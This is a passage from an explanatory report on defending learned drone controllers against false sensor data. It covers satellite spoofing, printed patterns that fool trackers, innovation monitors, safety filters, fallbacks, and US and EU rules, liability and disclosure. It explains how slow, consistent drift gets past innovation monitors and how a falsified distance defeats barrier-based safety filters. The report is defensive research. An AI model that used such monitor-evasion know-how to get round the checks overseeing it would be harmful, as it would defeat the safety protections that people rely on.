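The right limit for satellite positions is hard to determine. PX4's check for implausible measurements restricts sudden jumps, but the position estimate can still follow the gradual drift that Jung and colleagues tested, so the total error could grow well beyond any single accepted step. To certify a drone against a total error of 5 m, its designers would need another way to ensure that the error stayed within that limit.

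## Safeguards outside the policy

Some safeguards outside the policy are designed to keep false observations from reaching it. Others act after the policy, by changing a dangerous command or making a crash less harmful. Most of these safeguards can be used with both learned and conventional control.

### Comparing readings with a prediction

The innovation is the difference between a measurement and the extended Kalman filter's prediction of it, $z-h(\hat{x}^{-})$. Like PX4, the open-source autopilot ArduPilot rejects measurements with large innovations. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the autopilot predicts the drone's position from inertial readings. If the satellite-derived position jumps while the accelerometers register no sudden movement, the jump is probably false.

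This check is less effective against a small error that always points the same way. Ordinary noise causes innovations of similar size, so no single reading stands out. Each time the filter accepts a false reading, it moves its estimate slightly towards the false position, and the next prediction starts from there. The innovation therefore stays small while the estimate moves further from the truth. The error can also spread, because the filter uses satellite positions to correct other values too. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* lists speed, angles and gyroscope bias among them.

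A monitor can look for small errors by smoothing the innovations over time, though an alarm does not give the drone's true position. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) tested such a monitor on data from simulated ArduPilot flights. The monitor detected the faster drifts every time but missed most of the slowest ones. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten flights without an attack, which is twice the intended rate, but ten flights are too few to measure that rate well.

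A tighter limit would catch slower drifts but reject accurate readings more often. ArduPilot describes this trade-off for its failsafe, which responds when the estimator's results become unreliable. A looser limit lets a drone with a bad position estimate fly farther before it lands, while a tighter one can make a healthy drone land during an aggressive manoeuvre. Amazon claims nearly 6,000 flights a day, so a false alarm in 5% of them would cause about 300 needless landings daily.

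The autopilot also can't reject its satellite receiver's readings forever, because inertial estimates drift. If the estimated and satellite positions continue to differ, ArduPilot resets its estimate to the satellite position. This corrects ordinary drift, but it makes the estimate false if the satellite position is false.

### Sensors that fail in different ways

A second sensor is a useful check if whatever misleads the first does not mislead it too. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that software with a single camera has to recognise an object, or assume something about its size or the ground, before it can estimate a distance, whereas a stereo pair calculates distance from geometry without recognising anything. The umbrella in *FlyTrap* exploited an assumption about size. Stripes can mislead a stereo pair, which matches points between two pictures.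 A laser or radar rangefinder doesn't match points, so it could catch the stereo pair's mistake.

Running a second algorithm on the same two pictures would be a much weaker check, because repeating patterns misled both the conventional and the AI systems that the University of Florida team tested. The team changed the software for conventional algorithms to recognise such patterns and keep the system from choosing a wrong distance. It also modified the AI models to respond differently to these patterns. The team tested both defences in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the announcement gives no success rates.

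If two distance sensors disagree, a cautious rule is to brake for the shorter reading. An attacker then has to make both sensors overstate the distance to cause a late stop, but can halt the drone by making either one understate it. A third sensor allows a majority vote, which fails if the attacker can mislead two.

### Signed satellite messages

A satellite receiver works out its position from the time each signal takes to arrive and a message describing the satellite's orbit and clock. Galileo, the European satellite system, now adds a digital signature to its messages so that a receiver can check that they came from Galileo. EUSPA, the EU's space agency, says on its page *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* that the service became operational in July 2025 and is free to all users.

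The signature protects the message but not its arrival time, which determines the measured distance to the satellite. EUSPA plans a separate service to protect the distance measurement. IALA, an international body for marine navigation aids, points out that the current service makes spoofing easier to detect but does not prevent it or protect against jamming.

The receiver also has to support the service. In early 2026, the focus moved from building the system to getting manufacturers and operators to adopt it, according to the trade publication Inside GNSS. A receiver that finds an invalid signature can warn the user or exclude that satellite from its calculation, according to GNSS-SDR's *Introducing GNSS Navigation Message Authentication*. If it excludes several satellites, it may have too few to calculate a position, and the drone then has to rely on its other sensors. Weaknesses in the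 receiver itself are the manufacturer's responsibility, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo OSNMA Info Note*.

Signed messages should therefore make a false satellite position harder to produce, but they do nothing for a drone that navigates by camera.

### Filters that override unsafe commands

A safety filter checks each command before the drone carries it out. It uses a simple model of the drone's motion to predict what the command would do. If the command would use up the drone's safety margin too quickly, the filter replaces it with the closest command that would not. Many filters measure the margin with a control barrier function $b(s)$, which is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative outside it. Every command must then satisfy

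$$b(s_{t+1})\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)\,b(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state the model predicts after the command. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that the drone may use up in one step. If the drone starts in the safe region and every command meets the condition, the margin may shrink but never falls below zero.

For the braking drone, the margin could be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At 10 m/s and 15 m from the wall, the margin is 5 m. Flying on for a twelfth of a second uses up 0.83 m of the margin. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the drone may use up 1 m, so the filter lets it fly on. At 14 m from the wall, the margin is 4 m and the drone may use up only 0.8 m, so the filter starts to slow it.

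Now suppose an attacker adds 5 m to every distance reading. When the wall is 10 m away, the filter receives a distance of 15 m and again lets the drone fly on, although the drone needs all 10 m to stop. The filter soon starts to slow the drone, but too late, because it calculates the stopping distance to a point 5 m behind the real wall. If the policy keeps commanding full speed, the drone hits the wall at about 7 m/s. The filter can correct a bad policy but not a false distance, because it relies on the same readings as the policy.

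### Allowing for measurement error

According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), most modified versions of the barrier condition still assume that the true state is available. Versions that allow for measurement error date back to at least 2020, when *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* proposed one. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on a Segway with a stereo camera.

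One simple way to allow for error is to add an extra margin at the estimated state, but the margin may be too small when the error is large. Another way is to look for a command that is safe in every state the drone might be in. That can leave the drone stuck in front of an obstacle, because if the obstacle might be slightly to the left or right, neither turn is safe in every case.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its filter assumes the worst case for how the margin would change without control, but uses the estimated state to decide which way to steer. A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a trained network, which is faster but loses the formal guarantee. The table shows results from 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights per method, at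 the larger of two error levels.

| Filter | Unsafe flights | Ran out of time | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 0% | 4.33 s |
| Ordinary barrier filter | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s |
| Extra margin, adjusted in flight | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s |
| Safe in every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s |
| New filter, calculated | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s |
| New filter, learned | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s |

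The new filters avoided the unsafe flights while making flights less than 2% longer than the ordinary filter did. But each drone had to pass only one small obstacle, and the errors were random, constant during a flight and within a limit that the robust filters had been given. An attacker could change the error during the flight or exceed the limit.

The team also tested the learned version on a four-legged robot whose position estimate drifted. They added a constant error and set the filter's limit to cover both. The robot collided in three of ten runs with the ordinary filter and in none of ten with the new one. If the filters were equally good, there would still be about a one in ten chance that all three collisions happened with the ordinary one, so this is only modest evidence that the new filter is better. The test does illustrate the extra clearance the new filter needs. Because the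 drift grew during each run, the filter kept the robot's estimated position farther from the second obstacle than from the first.

An earlier filter, in *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026), was tested against a deliberate attack in simulation. An aircraft taxied along a runway, using a network to estimate its position from camera pictures. The attacker knew the network fully and could change each pixel by a limited amount. At every step, the filter calculated the range of positions the aircraft could actually be in, given the altered picture, and chose steering that was safe for all of them. In the example shown, the aircraft ran off the runway without the filter but stayed on it with the filter.

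Each step took about 32 milliseconds, but the pictures had only 128 pixels, far fewer than a drone's depth image. The method also assumes that one steering direction is safe in every possible position. That is often true near the edge of a runway but not in front of an obstacle. In the later comparison, which included a simpler simulated vehicle, this filter allowed collisions and often left the vehicle stuck.

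### A geofence and a false position

In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) flew a real quadrotor inside a 6 m by 6 m geofence, a virtual boundary it was not supposed to cross. The drone had two sets of position and speed readings, and the researchers falsified one position reading in four ways. Random noise caused no problem, but the other three attacks each made the drone leave the square even though an ordinary safety filter was running.

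The researchers then switched to a filter that compares the sensors with each other. It leaves out each reading in turn and checks whether the rest fit the drone's recent commands and expected motion. It keeps every state that passes this test, so it doesn't have to identify the false reading. It allows only commands that are safe for all of these states, and if there are none, it commands the drone to stop. With this filter, the drone returned to the square and continued its route under all four attacks, though in one case it kept farther from one side of the fence than it needed to.

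These flights are good evidence that a false position can defeat an ordinary geofence, and that comparing readings can make the geofence work again. They are weaker evidence about spoofing from outside the drone, because the researchers altered the data in software and used a copy of the first set of readings as the second. They also assumed that at most one reading was false, but two satellite receivers on the same drone would probably pick up the same false signals, so both could be wrong in the same way. A defence against outside spoofing would need at least one source of position that does not depend on satellites.

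An attacker might also falsify the drone's position and its view of obstacles together. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (2022) noted that researchers had given this combination less attention.

### Correcting a model's path from depth data

A separate avoidance module can protect a drone from some mistakes by a vision-language-action model. In *VLA-AN* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the model chooses waypoints and a heading, and an action module plans a path to the waypoints. If the path crosses an obstacle in the depth map, the module moves the path away from the obstacle's surface and recalculates the timing so that the drone can fly it.

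This arrangement could prevent a collision if a misleading sign made the model choose a waypoint behind a wall. It would not stop the drone from landing on the wrong roof if the path there were clear. The module also relies on the depth map, so it would miss a real obstacle that a pattern hid from the depth camera. According to the paper, the model receives the depth image too, so one false image could affect both the model and the module.

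Wu and colleagues report success rates of up to 98.1% for the whole system. They compared different training data, training stages and computing methods, but did not test the system without the action module or with falsified depth data. The module's contribution is therefore unknown, with or without an attack.

### Repairing corrupted commands

An attacker who has broken into the drone's software could overwrite the command on its way to the motors without changing the drone's observations. *ASGARD* places a small network, called a monitor, between the policy and the motors. The monitor learns in simulation to compare the command it receives with the drone's recent motion and expected next state. It passes on uncorrupted commands largely unchanged and repairs corrupted ones.

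When an attack corrupted one of the four command values, a simulated drone with the monitor completed about 95% of missions without a crash. The drone completed about 40% with an ordinary learned policy and 50% with ARMOR, which trains the policy to withstand false sensor data. When the attack corrupted all four values, the drone completed 67% of missions with the monitor and none with the other two methods.

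*ASGARD* excludes sensor attacks from its scope, and its monitor relies on the estimated state. If that estimate were false, the monitor might leave a harmful command unchanged or alter a good one, though the study did not test this.

### When a fallback is unsafe

If the drone detects a problem but can't correct it, it needs a fallback. By default, ArduPilot lands the drone if its estimator becomes unreliable in a flight mode that needs satellite positions. Its documentation describes a flight in which interference, probably from a nearby radio tower, produced false positions and speeds, and the drone switched to landing. But landing is safe only if the ground below is clear.

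| Limit or fallback | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Low mass | No sensor | Reduces harm but does not prevent a collision |
| Lower speed near people | Speed estimate and the people's positions | Software misses a person or underestimates the speed |
| Geofence | Position estimate | A false position hides that the drone has crossed the boundary |
| Landing | Height estimate and clear ground | The drone comes down on a road, on water or among people |
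| Hovering | Height, and position or speed | The drone drifts into something or its battery runs out |
| Returning to the start | Position estimate | The false position guides the return flight too |

Low mass is the only one of these safeguards that an attacker cannot undo by falsifying a sensor, but it limits what the drone can carry. Lower speed reduces impact energy and stopping distance. At 3 m/s, the braking drone stops in 0.9 m, compared with 10 m at 10 m/s. Overstating the distance to the wall by 5 m could still make the drone hit it, but with at most 9% of the energy it would have at 10 m/s. The drone can obey a fixed speed limit without knowing where people are, but it needs an accurate estimate of its own speed.

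A geofence works well against a policy that steers the drone off course, as long as the position it uses is accurate. A false position can also trigger the fence when the drone is safely inside it, and a programmed return could then take the drone somewhere less safe.

Stopping has similar problems, because a hovering drone without a reliable position or speed may drift in the wind. ArduPilot's hover option holds the drone's height but not its horizontal position. Landing also requires a reliable height estimate. Without one, two drones over Pendleton cut their motors in mid-air. An attacker who wants to capture the drone may also be trying to make it land.

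A fallback should rely on sensors that are not in doubt. If the satellite position looks wrong but the depth camera and height sensor agree, the drone could slow down and land where the camera shows clear ground. If the depth camera is in doubt, the drone should not use it to choose a landing site.

### What a convincing test needs

The test has to run in a closed loop and give the attacker full knowledge of the defence. A monitor that catches every sudden jump may miss a slow drift, and an attacker who knows this will use slow drift. It is reasonable to assume such an attacker, since Tan and colleagues cite research by Arnström and Teixeira on stealthy sensor attacks that deactivate safety filters.

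| Defence | Closed loop | Attacker who adapts to the defence | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rober and colleagues, barrier filters | Simulated drone and real walking robot | No, random or preset errors | Unsafe runs and collisions |
| Rober and colleagues, *GUARDIAN* | Simulation | No, the attack targeted the estimator alone | Departures from a safe region |
| Tan and colleagues | Simulated and real flight | No, preset attacks | Example flights that crossed a geofence |
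| Wu and colleagues | Simulated and real flight | No attack | Completed tasks |
| *ASGARD* | Simulation | No, preset and gradually growing attacks | Completed missions and breaches of safety bounds |

None of these tests combined real flight, an attacker who adapted to the defence, and a count of collisions. As in the attack studies, completed missions and breached safety bounds are poor substitutes for a collision count.

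To show with 95% confidence that an attack causes collisions in fewer than 1% of flights, researchers would need about 300 flights in a row under that attack without a collision. The result would cover only that attack, so they would have to search again for a stronger one whenever they changed the defence.

Repeating the same flights without an attack would show how often the defence stops or lands a healthy drone. Researchers should also record where each forced landing ends, because a drone that avoids a wall could still hit a person as it comes down.

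## What rules require of makers, operators and researchers

As of late 2026, the main US and EU rules for civil drones do not expressly require anyone to test a learned controller against deliberately false observations. Several require makers or operators to keep intruders out of a drone's radio links and software. But a printed pattern or a false satellite signal can mislead a drone without any intrusion, so a company could meet those requirements and still not know how its drone responds to either.

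### US rules within and beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107 of the US aviation regulations dates from 2016 and covers drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg). A 2021 amendment allows some flights over people, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. For many of these flights, the drone must meet limits on injury from physical impact and contain no "safety defects". The FAA could perhaps treat a tracker that flies into a patterned umbrella as a safety defect, but the rule sets no test for such a defect.

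Part 107 also requires the pilot to ensure that the drone poses no undue hazard to people if it goes out of control "for any reason", which is broad enough to include an attack. But a pilot can comply by keeping the drone away from people, without knowing how its control policy responds to false readings.

The pilot normally has to keep the drone in sight. Delivery companies that fly farther rely on individual waivers and exemptions, which may carry stricter conditions. A proposed rule, Part 108, would replace much of this case-by-case approval. According to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025), the rule would cover flights up to 400 feet (122 m) by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (599 kg) with their payload. At the same speed, a drone of that weight has about 150 times the kinetic energy of a 4 kg one.

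Part 108 is not yet law. The FAA proposed it in August 2025, and the final version has been under White House review since 10 July 2026. The FAA has until 7 December to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). Large changes seem unlikely. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the US Department of Transportation, said the public draft was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026).

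The FAA's proposed rule would require manufacturers to protect a drone's equipment, systems and networks from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions". According to Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025), this term includes malware and the effects of external systems, but not physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming. A patterned umbrella would almost certainly not count, because it gives nobody electronic access to the drone. False satellite signals are harder to classify, because they come from an external system and are not jamming, but they reach the drone through a receiver that is open to any signal on the right frequency. The FAA would have to settle this in the final rule or in guidance.

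Even if the duty covers spoofing, it may not lead to flight tests. The FAA has not chosen a cybersecurity standard, but it expects to accept one with requirements similar to those in the Cybersecurity Framework of NIST, the US standards institute. That framework helps organisations manage cyber risks, and a maker could follow it without measuring how often its drones collide under attack.

Operators would need a policy on unauthorised access and cyberattacks. They would also have to report, within 96 hours, any cybersecurity incident that led to a loss of control. Crowell & Moring point out that the 96 hours run from the incident, not from its discovery. An operator who took a week to trace a crash to a false position would have missed the deadline. The US Chamber of Commerce objects that operators might have to report breaches unrelated to drone flights (Beard, 2025, *U.S. Chamber calls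 on FAA to harmonize cyber reporting requirements*). It wants the duty limited to incidents that affect the safety of operations, which would still include an attack that caused a crash.

Another part of the proposal could make false observations more dangerous. The FAA explained in January 2026, when it reopened comments on this point, that drones would generally have the right of way over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. There are exceptions, for example near airports. A drone that follows this rule has to rely on the broadcasts it receives, as the simulated drone of Panda and colleagues did. AVweb also mentions a government audit that found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

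### European drone classes and risk assessment

EU law divides drone flights into open, specific and certified categories, in order of increasing risk. Many drones carry a class label from C0 to C6, showing that they meet a set of product requirements. Class C2, for drones under 4 kg, requires a data link protected against unauthorised access to the command and control functions. This protection makes a radio takeover harder but does not affect the camera's observations.

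When a class C0 or C1 drone follows a person in follow-me mode, it must stay within 50 m of the pilot and let the pilot regain control. The rule sets no minimum distance, although the danger in *FlyTrap* was that the drones came too close.

A delivery flight beyond the pilot's sight usually falls into the specific category. The operator must assess the risk and, in most cases, obtain an authorisation. The usual method, SORA, rates the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and combines the two ratings into a level from I to VI. At higher levels, the operator must provide stronger evidence that it has met a list of safety objectives. Operators in this category must also have measures against unlawful interference and unauthorised access.

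An aviation authority could ask for tests with false sensor data as part of this evidence, particularly at the higher levels. But the method doesn't specify a test for a learned policy under attack, so two authorities could reasonably ask for different evidence.

### EASA's guidance on machine learning

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, came closer to requiring such a test in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The agency asks applicants to identify the security risks that machine learning adds, document how they will reduce those risks, and verify that their measures work. It suggests considering "evasion" attacks, in which small changes to a model's inputs cause large changes in its outputs.

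This describes the attack on Pong well, but it doesn't cover a satellite position that drifts far from the true one, or the large distance error that made the braking drone fail. An applicant who tested only small changes could miss both problems.

EASA acknowledges in its paper that no commonly recognised protection for machine-learning systems has proved effective in all cases, and warns that their protection may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. It therefore asks designers to make these systems fail safely if a new kind of attack succeeds.

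By its own description, the paper is neither definitive nor detailed guidance. It covers only systems that assist or work with a person, so it leaves out drones that fly unsupervised. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", including operations with no person present. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August. It is the first version of the agency's guidance to cover the kind of control policy that most of the drone experiments attacked.

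### Two EU laws with aviation exclusions

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses the problem more directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against "adversarial examples", inputs designed to make a model fail. A draft European standard, *prEN 18282* (listed by iTeh Standards), would provide criteria for judging whether such measures are adequate. If Article 15 applied directly to drones, the maker of a learned avoidance system would probably have to deal with false observations.

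However, the Act exempts a list of product types, including drones, from most of its direct duties. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law, the Basic Regulation, so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components. Article 15 can therefore affect a drone maker only once its requirements become part of an aviation rule.

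In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, based on the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to individual areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025). An EASA rulemaking document lists makers of unmanned aircraft among those affected. In a paper for an Asia-Pacific conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators use early discussions to ask applicants for evidence of a model's robustness and a plan to detect cyber threats in service, though neither is a requirement for approval.

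An amending law that came into force in July 2026 moved the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. For drones, the timing depends mainly on when the aviation rules follow.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, excludes products certified under the Basic Regulation. A consumer drone with a class label has no such certificate, so the exclusion does not appear to cover it. The exclusion may or may not cover a delivery drone, depending on how its maker obtained approval.

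Since 11 September 2026, makers covered by this Act have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning due within 24 hours of learning of them. The main product duties start on 11 December 2027 and include regular security tests. Makers may have to include printed patterns in those tests, depending on what counts as a vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. The umbrella arguably exploits such a weakness, but a maker could argue that displaying a printed pattern is not a cyber threat.

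| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Duty to secure links and software | Duty to test the response to false sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 107 | In force | None specific | None specific |
| US Part 108 | Proposed | Yes, for makers and operators | None explicit |
| EU drone classes | In force | Protected data link in class C2 | None specific |
| EU specific category | In force | Yes, for operators | No set test, but an authority could ask for one |
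| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Non-binding | Yes, as guidance | Suggests considering evasion attacks and asks for proof that defences work |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Only through future aviation rules | Only through future aviation rules |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force, main duties from December 2027 | Yes, for makers of drones without an aviation certificate | Regular security tests, but unclear whether they include false sensor data |

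### A misled delivery drone hits a bystander

Suppose someone uses a false satellite position to draw a delivery drone off its route, without breaking into its software, and the drone injures a person on the pavement. A delivery company operates the drone, which its maker built around an avoidance model from another supplier.

The attacker's guilt is the easiest to establish. Deliberately injuring someone is a crime whatever the method, and recklessness may be enough to convict an attacker who only wanted to bring the drone down. US federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully damages or disables a civil aircraft in interstate commerce, and the FAA treats drones as aircraft. Sending false satellite signals without a licence is a separate offence.

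A printed pattern involves no radio signal, so prosecutors might also consider computer-crime law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to knowingly transmit information and so intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. EU law covers serious interference with an information system by inputting data. A court would have to decide whether showing a picture to a camera counts as transmitting information or inputting data. The answer matters most when the drone is only captured or disrupted, because the ordinary law on violence already applies if someone is hurt.

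An injured person is more likely to get compensation by suing a company than by suing the attacker, who may never be found or may have no money. In the United States, the claimant would usually have to show that the operator was negligent, for example by flying low over a busy street with no independent check on the drone's position. Negligence would be easier to prove if the operator had ignored a warning about spoofing.

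Some European countries do not require proof of fault. In Germany, the keeper of an aircraft is liable for injuries it causes in an accident. If someone uses the aircraft without the keeper's knowledge and consent, that person is liable instead, unless the keeper's own fault made the use possible, in which case both are liable. This rule clearly applies to a stolen aircraft, but it is less clear whether a person who falsifies a drone's position is "using" it, since the drone is still flying itself.

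A claim against the maker depends on whether the drone was defective. In many US states, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. It would be strong evidence for the claimant if competing drones already had an inexpensive position check that would have caught the false signal. The maker could argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause, but this is a weaker argument if the attack was foreseeable. US courts disagree about how far federal aviation law displaces state rules on the standard of care.

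The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. As under the old directive, a maker cannot reduce what it owes the injured person merely because someone else's act contributed to the harm. The claimant must still establish a defect, but a court can presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

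Because no testing rule sets the position error that a delivery drone must withstand, the court has to decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect, probably after hearing experts who disagree. If a rule did set a limit, a drone that failed at half that error would look defective.

The directive also covers defective components, so the supplier of the avoidance model could be liable. The supplier could argue that the model worked as intended and that the drone's maker fed it unprotected position data. The contract between the two companies may decide which of them ultimately pays, but it cannot take away the injured person's claim. A researcher who released the model free of charge, outside any commercial activity, would not be liable under the directive, though a maker who built it into a drone still could be.

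The AI Act requires suppliers of the largest general-purpose models to test them adversarially. But that duty concerns large-scale risks from the model itself, and a supplier could meet it without testing the model in a drone.

### Whether to publish an attack

EU law generally lets makers avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. Now that *FlyTrap* is public, a maker of tracking drones would find it hard to use the defence against the bystander's claim.

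The researchers notified DJI and HoverAir before they published, and their paper includes code and videos. Tom's Hardware's *California scientists 'FlyTrap attack' on DJI drones demonstrated* quotes the lead author, Shaoyuan Xie, on the "urgent needs for security improvements" before such tracking systems spread further in critical infrastructure. The article does not mention a fix from either maker.

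Open release lets people other than the maker test a defence. Outsiders could not test Amazon's lidar repair, which the company declined to explain. Open release also helps people develop new defences. *FlyTrap* presents an attack designed to evade existing defences that look for inconsistencies in a tracker's output over time. Anyone developing a better check needs to try it against that attack, and a written description may not be enough to reproduce it.

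The argument for withholding details is that drones already in use stay vulnerable until the maker develops a fix and owners install it. A new tracking model needs its own flight tests because an update can introduce faults, as one apparently did before the Pendleton crashes. Some drones may also need hardware that an update cannot add, such as obstacle sensors.

EU lawmakers have accepted part of this argument. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to have a policy for coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and agree with the maker on when to publish it. Makers will also have to publish information about vulnerabilities they have repaired, but they may wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing sooner would do more harm than good. These requirements don't settle what a researcher should do when no repair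 is coming. Waiting indefinitely would keep owners from learning about the risk and let the maker avoid the cost of a repair.

The balance also depends on what the researchers release. Most of the patterns in *FlyTrap* did little against networks they were not designed for, so releasing them with the test code would help defenders more than attackers. The pattern that worked on three commercial drones is more sensitive, because someone could print and use it without understanding the method. Researchers could publish the results and the conditions in which the attack worked, but share that pattern only with makers and other laboratories until a fix was available. But they would have to decide whom to trust, and might exclude independent testers or people facing a stalker's drone.

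In the United States, the proposed Part 108 might involve the regulator earlier, because a maker would have to tell the FAA about an "identified hazard" in an approved drone model within 10 days. The proposal does not define "hazard", but the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the FAA could reasonably include cybersecurity incidents. If the term also covered a flaw that researchers had demonstrated but no attacker had used, a private report to the maker could start the 10-day period. The FAA would then learn of the flaw even if the researchers never published it.
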